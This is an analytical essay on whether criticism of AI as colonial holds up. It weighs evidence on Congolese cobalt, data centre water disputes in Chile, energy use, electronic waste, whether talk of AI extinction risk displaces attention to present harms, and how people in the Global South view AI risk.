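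The conference paper *AI Colonialism* (2025) cites data workers in India, Kenya and the Philippines to support the argument about labour, and there is good evidence that some of them fare badly. The environmental argument is harder to establish because most of the world's metal, water and electricity goes to uses other than AI. Critics have to show not only that a mine pollutes or a data centre drains a well, but also how much of the damage is due to AI.

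The graphics processing units (GPUs) that run most AI each contain at least 20 minerals, according to Latitude Media, an energy news site. Refiners, many of them in China, purify the metals from mined ore. Factories, chiefly in East Asia, make the chips, and technology companies install them in data centres. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *Energy demand from AI* that servers use about 60% of a modern data centre's electricity, and cooling uses from 7% to over 30%. Old servers end up as electronic waste.

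### Cobalt from the Congo

Critics often cite cobalt. A writer in Peoples Dispatch, a left-wing news outlet, links cobalt from the Democratic Republic of the Congo to electric vehicles, data centres and advanced computing. The country produced 73% of the 270,000 tonnes mined worldwide in 2025, according to the Cobalt Institute's *Cobalt Market Report 2025* (2026), which an industry association commissioned.

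The best-known complaint is a lawsuit filed in Washington in December 2019 by Congolese families whose children had died or suffered crippling injuries while digging for cobalt. They alleged that Apple, Dell, Microsoft, Tesla and Google's parent, Alphabet, profited from forced child labour. The companies replied that they only bought cobalt through a global supply chain and did not run the mines. A US appeals court ruled for the companies in March 2024, holding that buying cobalt this way did not make them participants in a venture with the mines.

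The lawsuit concerned artisanal mining, where people dig with simple tools, often without a permit. By the end of 2024, when prices were very low, artisanal miners produced less than 2% of the world's cobalt, according to the Cobalt Institute. The true share may be higher, since the industry has an interest in a low figure and hand-dug ore is hard to trace once traders have sold it on. Still, nearly all Congolese cobalt now appears to come from large industrial mines. In 2023 Amnesty International and a Congolese partner organisation documented forced evictions around expanding mines in Kolwezi, the centre of the industry.

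The profits flow to China as well as to the North. Mines with majority Chinese owners supplied 72% of Congolese cobalt in 2025, and China refined 79% of the world's cobalt. If China belongs to the Global South, most of this is extraction by one Southern country from another. Either way, it fits the definition of extractivism, because Congo exports most of its cobalt as hydroxide, a half-processed material that foreign refiners finish.

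Congo's government has used its position, however. In February 2025, when hydroxide was selling for as little as $5.60 a pound, it banned cobalt exports, and that autumn it replaced the ban with quotas that run until the end of 2027. By December the price was $25.25. The basic quota for 2026 is 87,000 tonnes, less than half of the roughly 197,000 tonnes that Congo mined in 2025. At the December price, it would be worth about twice as much as all of that output at the February price:

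(87,000 × 25.25) / (197,000 × 5.60) ≈ 2.0

A colony could not have done this. It is less clear how much of the extra money will reach people in Kolwezi.

### How much of the cobalt is for AI?

The Cobalt Institute has no separate category for AI, so anyone who wants to know AI's share has to estimate it. World demand in 2025 was 276,000 tonnes:

- **Electric vehicles:** 113,000 tonnes (41%)
- **Phones, laptops and other portable devices:** 93,000 tonnes (34%)
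- **Superalloys, heat-resistant metals used in jet engines and gas turbines:** 20,000 tonnes (7%)
- **Stationary batteries:** 6,200 tonnes (2%)
- **Everything else, such as cutting tools, catalysts and pigments:** about 44,000 tonnes (16%)

Data centres use stationary batteries, and some now generate their own power with gas turbines. Aircraft account for about 11,500 tonnes of the cobalt in superalloys, which leaves 8,500 tonnes for gas turbines and all other uses. Even if AI were responsible for all of those 8,500 tonnes and for the 6,200 tonnes in the world's stationary batteries, its share of the 276,000 tonnes of total cobalt demand would be 5.3%. The real share must be far lower, because most of these turbines and batteries have nothing to do with AI.

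Manufacturers also put larger batteries in portable devices to run AI features. Cobalt demand for portable devices grew by 15,000 tonnes in 2025. If AI caused all of this growth, it would add another 5.4 percentage points to its share, but the Cobalt Institute attributes part of the growth to people replacing old devices. Even on these generous assumptions, AI's total share stays below 11%, and a few per cent is more likely.

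Without AI, Congolese mines would still produce nearly as much cobalt, mostly for cars and phones. Criticism of cobalt mining therefore applies much more to the car and electronics industries than to AI. A technology company that buys from a mine whose owners evict people still has no excuse, because buying even a small share of the output supports the mine. But someone who wanted to help people in Kolwezi by changing what the world buys would start with car makers.

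Critics would have a better case with other metals. The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030* cites a 2025 IEA estimate that the growth of data centres would require 512,000 tonnes of copper in 2030, about 2% of world demand in 2024. The figure was 3% for rare earths and 11% for gallium, which is used in power electronics. These estimates cover all data centres, not only those for AI. Gallium has the highest percentage of the three, but China, which also builds advanced AI, refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to the IEA.

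Copper links AI to Congo more strongly than cobalt does. Congolese miners get both metals from the same ore, typically ten tonnes of copper for each tonne of cobalt, and a high copper price encourages them to keep digging even when cobalt is cheap.

### Google and Amazon in Santiago

For a data centre's neighbours, the water it takes from the local aquifer matters more than its share of world demand. In early 2020 Google received initial approval for a $200 million data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile. It planned to cool the servers with groundwater from three wells, although the country had been in drought for about a decade. Campaigners put the planned use at 169 litres a second, or 14.6 million litres a day. At that rate, presumably a maximum, the data centre would use 5.3 billion litres a year, more than 2% of the cooling water that all the world's data centres used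 in 2025, as estimated in Rystad Energy's *Tech Thirst*.

In December 2020 the municipality and 14 residents challenged the approval in an environmental court, arguing that the project could harm the water supply and air quality. Google then announced that it would no longer cool the servers with water, and in February 2022 it applied to install air-cooled condensers instead. The municipality and 13 of the residents withdrew, according to the Climate Case Chart, a database of climate lawsuits.

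In February 2024 the one remaining resident won a partial reversal of the permit, and the court required a new assessment of the effects on water that took climate change into account, according to Reuters' *Chile partially pulls Google data center permit, seeks tougher environmental checks* (2024). Google said it would keep working with the authorities' requirements, according to Rappler. That September it announced a complete overhaul of the project, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google to halt data centre project in Santiago to address environmental concerns* (2024).

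The residents got most of what they wanted on water, but a dry cooling system may need more electricity. The engineering firm Arup points out that using water can make cooling more efficient in some weather. Cerrillos is also an imperfect example of harm from AI, since Google received its first approval more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. And the case is limited evidence of how companies treat the Global South, because Chile is a high-income country with specialised environmental courts. People in a poorer country might have had nowhere to take their complaint.

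In 2026 another group of Santiago residents lost an environmental challenge to a data centre complex that Amazon plans to build about eight kilometres north of the city centre, near a green hill used for recreation. The residents argued that the project's permit ignored a high-voltage power line that the site would need. Amazon said that it aimed to use minimal energy and water and had met the environmental requirements. In April the environmental authorities let the project go ahead and said that any power line should have its own assessment, according to Reuters' *Amazon's Chile data center moves ahead after residents lose environmental challenge* (2026). Separate assessments favour the developer, because officials will find it very hard to refuse a power line once the data centre that needs it has been built.

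Critics sometimes blame data centres for shortages they didn't cause. Montevideo, the capital of Uruguay, nearly ran out of fresh water in the drought of 2023, and its tap water became unsafe to drink. UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), a United Nations press release, correctly says that this coincided with plans for a water-intensive data centre. Residents had good reason to object to the plan, but Google had not built the data centre yet, so the drought is not evidence of how data centres affect water supplies.

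### Where the electricity and water go

In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's total. Consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. A United Nations University study, *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), gives a slightly lower total of 448 TWh and attributes about a fifth of it to AI, roughly 90 TWh or 0.3% of the world's electricity.

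Very little of this takes place in the poorer countries of the Global South. Aczel and colleagues estimate that nearly half of the world's data centres are in the United States. In 2025, the IEA projected that data centres' electricity consumption would grow by about 530 TWh between 2024 and 2030, with about 240 TWh of the growth in the United States, 175 in China, 45 in Europe and 15 in Japan. That leaves about 55 TWh for all other countries, so the South's share of the growth is at most about 43% if it includes China and about 10% if it doesn't. In 2024, data centres used less than one kilowatt-hour of electricity per person in Africa and about 540 per person in the United States.

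Estimates of data centres' water use differ by a factor of twenty. Rystad Energy counts only the water that data centres consume directly for cooling, 222 billion litres in 2025. Aczel and colleagues arrive at 4.5 trillion litres by calculating the water needed to produce data centres' electricity. Neither figure is wrong, because they measure different things. For a town that shares an aquifer with a data centre, only the local part of the direct figure is relevant.

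Aczel and colleagues also compare their total with the basic domestic needs of more than 600 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa. The comparison conveys the amount vividly, but readers could easily conclude that data centres are taking water from Africans, when very few data centres are in Africa. Kaveh Madani, who directs the institute behind the study, is more careful in an article by the Reuters journalist David Stanway. He says AI will not run out of water or electricity worldwide, but that badly planned data centres could add to existing shortages in particular places.

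Unlike a drained well, carbon dioxide affects people everywhere, and poor countries are often the least able to cope with a hotter climate. Aczel and colleagues estimate that generating electricity for data centres produced 189 million tonnes of emissions in 2025. If AI accounts for a fifth of that, its share is about 38 million tonnes, or 0.1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from energy. Regilme is right that these emissions add to damage in the South, but for now AI's contribution is small.

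### Why governments want data centres

Several governments in the Global South are trying to attract data centres. Chile's president, José Antonio Kast, has promised to reduce red tape, and Amazon plans to spend more than $4 billion in the country over 15 years. India has announced a 20-year tax holiday for data centres. Governments hope for jobs, and many also want more control over their data and computing. A foreign company's data centre provides only some of that control. Under a 2018 American law, for example, courts can order American companies to hand over data they store abroad.

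Vijay Tiwari and Kaif Siddiqui, two Indian legal scholars, oppose the bargain in an essay for The Wire. They compare it to a 1991 World Bank memo, signed by its chief economist, Lawrence Summers, which called the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in the lowest-wage country "impeccable". Summers later said the memo was ironic. Tiwari and Siddiqui fear that companies facing protests in the North will move data centres to India and build them in places that are home to tribal communities and to Dalits, whom the caste system treats as untouchable. They add that data centres create few jobs once built.

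The critics are probably right about jobs, and tax breaks make the deal worse. But their main worry is a prediction, and the IEA's figures give it little support so far, since most of the growth is still in the United States and China. Even if the prediction comes true, it will be hard to describe the result as one country exploiting another, because an elected Indian government will have invited the companies, and richer Indians will share in the benefits while poorer ones lose land or water.

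### Old servers

AI infrastructure could produce up to 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year by 2030, according to UNRIC, and recyclers in low-income economies with few safeguards would process much of it. That would be about 3% of the 82 million tonnes that a 2024 United Nations report forecast for that year. As with cobalt, AI would add to a problem caused mostly by phones, televisions and household appliances.

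Workers in informal scrapyards burn cables to recover the copper and can be severely harmed by the fumes, which can contain lead and dioxins. But the forecast of 2.5 million tonnes is for waste produced, not waste exported, and large companies have reasons to keep old servers out of these scrapyards, such as protecting the customer data on the drives.

Since January 2025 the Basel Convention, a treaty on the waste trade, has required exporters to obtain the receiving country's consent for all electronic waste. The United States, which has nearly half of the data centres, has never ratified it. Exporters can also avoid the requirement by declaring old servers as second-hand equipment. Sometimes the declaration is true, and a server that an American company has retired may run for years in Lagos before anyone scraps it.

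## Does attention to extinction crowd out attention to present harms?

The displacement claim is that attention to extinction takes attention, money or regulation away from harms already happening. Testing it means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the attention to extinction. Suppose a newspaper publishes 20 articles about AI one year, all on present harms, and 100 the next, 70 on present harms and 30 on extinction. Coverage of present harms has more than tripled. But if the newspaper would have published 100 articles on AI anyway, the extinction stories displaced 30 others. If fear of extinction made the editors interested in AI, those stories may have displaced none.

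Critics apply the crowding-out claim to public concern, news coverage, research funding, lawmakers' time, and corporate accountability. It could be true of some of these and false of others.

### Sentient machines and the pause letter

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, Adrienne Williams, Milagros Miceli and Timnit Gebru applied the claim to data workers in *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema. Williams had worked as a delivery driver for Amazon, and Miceli had studied annotators in Syria, Bulgaria and Argentina. The essay argues that "talk of sentient machines only distracts us" from holding corporations accountable for exploiting labour.

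The essay's targets were films such as *The Terminator* and news about a Google engineer who thought a chatbot was sentient. These differ somewhat from the existential risk framing, since someone can fear losing control of a machine without believing that it feels anything. The essay contains plenty of evidence of exploitation, but its evidence of distraction is that the engineer's story was among the most discussed AI news of the time.

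The claim became a direct reply to extinction warnings in March 2023, after the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on large language models by Gebru, Emily Bender and others. In their reply of 31 March, quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, they complained that the letter's useful proposals were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". In the summary on DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that AI's harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations", and that regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

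Sarah Myers West, who directs the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, said in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* that the letter calling for a pause "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". A compulsory pause would itself have severely regulated the companies she criticises, but it would not have raised wages in Nairobi.

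### What readers worry about

The best evidence concerns public opinion. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Each experiment had four groups. Three read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing consistent across groups.

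Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised after the first experiment that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so they also asked separately how likely an outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be.

The extinction headlines did make people more worried about extinction. On a scale of 1 to 5, they raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a 10-point scale, the third experiment found a rise of 0.31, which could be chance. Their effects on views of *immediate* harms were as follows:

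| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
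| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large an effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about three or four would pass by chance, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

If reading about extinction reduced concern about immediate harms, the effects would be negative, and only one is. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of 10, a result that just misses statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The simple average of the two estimates is a drop of 0.16 points, while for the perceived likelihood of immediate harms it is a rise of about 0.2. The title is therefore slightly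 too confident. Hoes and Gilardi's statement in the text that they found no consistent evidence of distraction is better. Every group in the third experiment also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

All of the participants lived in the United States or Britain and answered right after reading a few headlines, so the experiments cannot show what years of such headlines do or how people in Kenya or India would respond. The comparison with people who read nothing also leaves out one way that displacement could happen. An extinction story may replace a story about data workers in the newspaper. Readers could still worry about job losses and misinformation, two of the immediate harms that most concerned the participants, without hearing of Sama.

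A message-testing study also suggests that extinction competes poorly with other AI concerns for the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions, which showed them four messages at a time and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

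Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction seriously and want the public to demand regulation. They conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, which is close to the opposite of crowding out present harms. However, their method only ranks messages against one another, so one theme had to come last even if every message moved people. The result is also discouraging for decolonial critics, since inequality did badly too and none of the six themes was the treatment of workers abroad.

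### How much of the news is about extinction

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to classify the negative effects of AI in 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Some articles covered several kinds of risk:

- **Societal risks**, such as job losses and election misinformation: 50.6%
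- **Legal and rights-related risks**, such as privacy violations and discrimination: 32.9%
- **Cognitive risks**, such as relying too much on AI: 14.2%
- **Content safety risks**, such as child abuse material: 8.3%
- **Existential risks**, including loss of control: 7.2%
- **Environmental risks**: 1.9%

The share for existential risks was lowest in African outlets and highest in European and Middle Eastern ones, at 9%. These figures are approximate, because the researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they looked for, and the model clearly misclassified about 15% of the effects in a checked sample.

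Extinction did not dominate coverage of AI's dangers, even though the period includes the pause letter and the 2023 extinction statement. But a small share can still matter to a subject that gets almost no coverage. Journalists wrote about existential risks nearly four times as often as about environmental ones, and the economic risks that Allaham and colleagues describe are lost jobs and unstable markets, not annotators' pay. If editors had given data work a third of extinction's share, far more people would know about it. It is unclear whether they would have, since they could also have used the space for other topics, such as celebrity deepfakes.

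Averages over nearly three years cannot show whether attention to extinction crowds out attention to present harms. A better test would look at weeks when extinction was in the news, such as the first week of June 2023, and check whether coverage of labour and the environment fell below the level expected from the overall growth in AI coverage.

### Research money

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the worry as one about finite talent, funding and attention, and finds that AI safety and AI ethics researchers work in isolation from each other. This separation makes it less likely that safety research takes money from ethics research, because a foundation that funds alignment research might never have considered funding a study of annotators.

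Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) argue in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that funding for AI ethics has continued. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The paper relies heavily on a 2023 analysis for effective altruists by someone who worked in AI governance and admitted to being closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics. Neither source is neutral, but readers can check the grants.

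The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, an American group that campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. It gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. On an annual basis, the newer grants are larger:

- **Algorithmic Justice League:** from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year
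- **DAIR:** from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year

In November 2023, ten American foundations also promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. This contradicts any prediction that such money would quickly disappear. But foundations plan grants months ahead, so a slower effect is still possible, and they might have given more if nobody had mentioned extinction. DAIR's grant is the most relevant here because the institute helped start the Data Workers' Inquiry in 2024. Little other evidence on funding concerns labour in the Global South.

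The same analysis found that when Google searches about extinction from AI rose, searches about AI ethics groups or present harms generally did not fall, with the partial exception of copyright. Its author called this weak evidence, because other events could have affected both kinds of search.

The case that attention to extinction displaces work on present harms looks stronger for talent than for money. Silva and Oduro found that safety papers overtook ethics papers at leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Some of the people who wrote the safety papers might otherwise have studied discrimination, but others would have worked on technical problems such as making image recognition faster.

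### What lawmakers discuss

The clearest support for the claim that attention to extinction crowds out attention to present harms is the agenda of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four sessions on risks were about misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, while the fourth covered a wide range of subjects, from elections to human rights. The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of that summit, narrowed its focus in 2026 to emerging risks from the most advanced systems, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins.

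Swoboda and colleagues think the summit's focus was to be expected, because international meetings deal with global problems. Climate summits, for example, discuss warming and not habitat loss. The British hosts likewise said that national governments and existing international bodies could handle other harms. This is a reasonable answer for a biased welfare algorithm in Birmingham but a poor one for data work, which is among the most international labour problems. The Nairobi moderators spent years establishing that a Kenyan court could hear their case against Meta.

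Governments do not seem to have stopped addressing present harms because of concern about extinction. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that focused on catastrophic risks from the largest models but signed several on deepfakes and other fake content.

This record has persuaded at least one prominent critic. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, who admitted he was wrong about distraction. He thinks the predicted distraction has occurred neither in individual opinion nor in the coalitions that influence policy. In his view, campaigners for AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other since Biden's order, despite their reluctance to work together.

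MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk subdomain* counts the topics covered in about 1,000 laws, proposals and other policy documents. The most widely covered risks are security weaknesses, governance failure, unreliable systems, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The least covered include environmental harm, the concentration of power, and the economic and cultural devaluation of human work, which are three of the subjects decolonial critics care about most. But loss of control isn't among the most covered risks either, so if anything crowded these subjects out, it was more likely privacy and security than extinction.

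MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI lifecycle stages* adds that the documents mention risks most often in connection with AI already in use, and less often in connection with collecting and processing data, the stage at which annotators do much of their work. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that most of the documents are American and many are only proposals. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) notes that the underlying database typically leaves out general laws that merely affect AI, so it would probably not include a Kenyan labour law that protected annotators along with everyone else.

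In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute supported labour campaigners directly by joining unions and Oxfam America in signing a letter to Congress. The letter, published in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), asks for strong protections against the harm that employers do with AI. It counts against the view that the institute's concern with extinction leaves no room for workers, though the workers it covers are American.

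### Distant danger as a company's excuse

Some critics think AI companies talk about extinction to avoid responsibility for what they do now. Swoboda and colleagues attribute a version of this view to Thorstad, who argued in 2024 that such talk lets companies look concerned about safety while reducing the pressure on them to fix present problems.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives in harmful industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the dangers of their products, and that frightening people would be a risky way to avoid regulation. They add that AI companies do react to present harms, citing Google's withdrawal of an image generator in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. That example shows only that Google reacts to public embarrassment, which a company can do while ignoring people its customers never see.

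The disputes in Kenya are a better test, because companies there had to answer for specific harms to data workers and content moderators. Meta and OpenAI both used outsourcing as their excuse, without invoking superintelligence. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, even sided with the critics on extinction, saying that AI's current problems deserved full attention and expressing scepticism about speculative predictions. The claim that extinction distracts from present harms can therefore serve a company's interests as easily as the fear of extinction can.

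Companies may still use fear of extinction elsewhere, especially in lobbying. If a company asked legislators to regulate future superintelligence instead of wages, data or pollution, that would be evidence of this. Public warnings about extinction do not show that a company has made such a request.

### Neglect without displacement

In experiments in two rich countries, reading about extinction did not make people care less about present harms, at least in the short term. Grants and laws have not matched the more extreme predictions about money and regulation. A weaker effect on funding or news coverage is possible but untested, as is the claim about lobbying. The crowding-out claim has some support where an agenda is short and its organisers deliberately choose extinction, as at Bletchley Park. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the question as open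 for institutions. None of this research measures whether talk of extinction reduced attention to workers in the Global South.

These workers could be neglected for reasons other than attention to extinction. Williams and colleagues complained in their Noema essay that researchers in *ethical* AI had worked mostly on transparency and removing bias from data, and had given too little attention to exploited labour. Those researchers were already working on present harms. *20+ Groups Tell Congress*, from Turkopticon, an organisation of online pieceworkers, lists 21 participants in the US Senate's private forum on AI and innovation in October 2023, including 12 industry executives and one labour leader. Turkopticon was objecting to the industry's influence, not to talk of extinction.

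Lawmakers who worry that talk of extinction distracts from present harms may still overlook the Global South. A committee of Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* summarises the near-term security risks the committee listed: cyber attacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. The paper argues that focusing on immediate harms does not adequately capture what AI could do to the Global South either.

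Extinction talk also became less prominent at the summits without much benefit to poorer countries. In Paris in February 2025, more than 60 countries endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes the refusal to the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", although Britain said that the statement was too vague about governance and neglected national security. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Annotators in Nairobi have little to gain if governments replace talk of extinction with talk of growth and competition with China.

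## Do people in the Global South reject extinction risk as a concern?

Pollsters have rarely asked people in the Global South about extinction from AI, but answers to the most closely related questions don't suggest that they dismiss the danger. Their views help test whether the fear belongs to a Western elite, because if it does, people in the South should share it less than people in the North. Polls do find more enthusiasm for AI in many poorer countries. Researchers and public figures from the South disagree with one another about the danger.

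### Polls about AI as a threat

The polling company Ipsos has come closest to asking about the existential risk framing. It asked people how real they considered the threat of an AI-based defence system "becoming a threat to humanity by breaking free of human control". In 2024 an average of 60% across the countries surveyed called this threat very or somewhat real, according to Manifold's *Public opinion, late 2025*, a page where people bet on the next year's result. Because the question is about a military system, some respondents may have been thinking of armed drones or *The Terminator*. The average also doesn't show how answers differed between countries.

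A poll by The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, says more about the South because four of its five countries are there. The Elders' *Existential threats* summarises answers from about 2,000 people each in South Africa, Brazil, India, Indonesia and the United States in August 2024. Overall, 60% saw AI as a significant threat. Even if every single American had said so, the average for the four Southern countries would still have been 50%, counting each country equally:

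(5 × 60 − 100) / 4 = 50

The Americans were surely not unanimous, so the true figure for the Global South is higher. But a "significant threat" need not mean extinction. In the same poll, 81% were worried about automation taking jobs and 80% feared AI-driven cyberattacks, and many people may have been thinking of these. More people saw climate change (76%) and pandemics (71%) as significant threats than saw AI as one.

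In a larger poll from 2026, the British research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, seven of them in the Global South. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that the most common fears included job losses, misuse and loss of human control over advanced AI, and that many respondents described AI that "takes control". People in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were the most likely to expect AI to make society better, while Americans and Canadians were the most negative. But Zhang and Johnson compare countries only on that general question, so most Nigerians could be hopeful about AI and still worry about controlling it.

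Ordinary people in the North don't give extinction much priority either. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. If making AI extinction a top priority is an elite habit, most Americans don't share it. In Kekst CNC's *Munich Security Index 2026*, people in the G7, a group of large rich democracies, were most concerned about cyberattacks, economic crises and disinformation, while people in Brazil, India, China and South Africa put climate change first.

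### Trusting AI and wanting it regulated

Figures on how much people like or trust AI do not measure how dangerous they think it is, though both critics and enthusiasts cite them as if they did. *Click, Trust, Rule* (Hampson, Samson and Simpson, 2025) shows why this is a mistake. The study surveyed 13,515 internet users in 16 countries in early 2025, asking how much they trusted AI and whether they agreed that "my government needs to do more to regulate AI".

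| Region | Trust AI | Want more regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 76% | 86% |
| Latin America | 59% | 80% |
| Asia-Pacific | 57% | 81% |
| Europe | 41% | 81% |
| North America | 31% | 80% |

Trust varies by 45 percentage points between regions, but support for regulation varies by only six, and Africa ranks highest on both. At least 62% of the African respondents must have both expressed trust and supported regulation, since 76 + 86 − 100 = 62. However, the regional labels are broader than the samples. "Africa" is 1,002 internet users in Kenya and South Africa, and "Asia-Pacific" combines India and Indonesia with Japan, South Korea and Australia.

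People also trusted AI less when it was described as more powerful. Across all 16 countries, 52% trusted AI in general, 46% trusted AI that performs at a human level on most tasks, and 40% trusted AI that surpasses humans on nearly all of them. In *Ipsos Global Survey*, an article about the results, Hampson, Samson and Simpson (2025) suggest that terms such as "super intelligence" make people think of dystopias. They attribute the high trust in Africa to hopes that AI will improve access to health care and to public and financial services. Someone can want a cheaper diagnosis from AI without having a view on whether its makers could control a superintelligence.

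Enthusiasm and anxiety about AI can grow together. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's research institute HAI, reports that the share of people worldwide who think AI products do more good than harm rose from 55% to 59% between 2024 and 2025, while the share who say these products make them nervous rose to 52%. Nervousness increased most in India, by 14 points, while excitement there rose by only two.

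### Who answers the polls

Many international polls rely on people who have signed up to answer questions online. Ipsos (2025), for example, interviewed 23,586 adults under 75 online in 30 countries for its survey of global threats. Such a panel can resemble the population fairly well in the United States, but in India or Kenya it leaves out much of the rural population and most of the very poor, and the people it reaches are more educated and more urban than the country as a whole.

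Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, avoided much of this problem in early 2025 by interviewing people in person in India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Brazil, Mexico and Argentina. Its report, *How People Around the World View AI*, found much less enthusiasm. Across the 25 countries surveyed, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. The share who were mainly excited did not exceed 30% in any country. About half of Brazilians were mainly concerned, one of the highest shares in the survey, although Brazilians were among the most positive in the Public First poll a year later. Differences in questions and samples may explain some of that contrast.

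Pew also found that less educated people were generally more concerned about AI, and that people who use the internet almost constantly were more likely to be mainly excited. A panel of educated internet users will therefore tend to exaggerate a country's optimism, especially where the fewest people are online. This could explain some of the difference in mood between North and South, but probably not all of it, because the gap in trust separating Kenya and South Africa from North America is so large.

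Many people have no settled opinion on extinction risk from AI. Only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans told Pew they had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with about half of people in Japan, Germany, France and the United States. It would be odd to say that someone who has barely heard of AI accepts or rejects the existential risk framing.

Small changes in a questionnaire also matter more when opinions are weak. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025) draws on answers from more than 48,000 people in 16 Latin American countries between 2017 and 2023. Fear of losing work to AI was widespread throughout but peaked in 2018, probably because the question was asked differently that year and media coverage was heavy. Lau and Nugroho (2026) write in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question that is easy to understand in one country may confuse people in another. They say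 that no standardised worldwide data on attitudes to AI existed before 2026, when Gallup, an American polling company, began collecting it in more than 140 countries in partnership with Microsoft.

The evidence doesn't support a confident claim about what people in the Global South think of extinction risk, but it counts against the simple version of the elite theory, that only rich Westerners would worry about uncontrollable machines. A proper test would interview people face to face in perhaps ten countries each in the Global North and South, with the same wording everywhere, and ask separately how likely they think extinction is and how much it matters to them.

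### Six dangers for poorer countries

The case for worrying about advanced AI can start from problems that poorer countries already have. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, consider systems that could do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they thought likely within five to ten years. They leave China out of the Global South, so their argument doesn't depend on how one classifies it. They describe six ways in which such systems could make existing weaknesses worse:

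1. **A harsher economy.** Many poor countries compete by offering cheap labour. If AI can do telemarketing or IT support, Northern companies can stop sending that work abroad, and better robots could later do the same to factory work. Most of the gains would go to rich countries and China, where the leading developers are.
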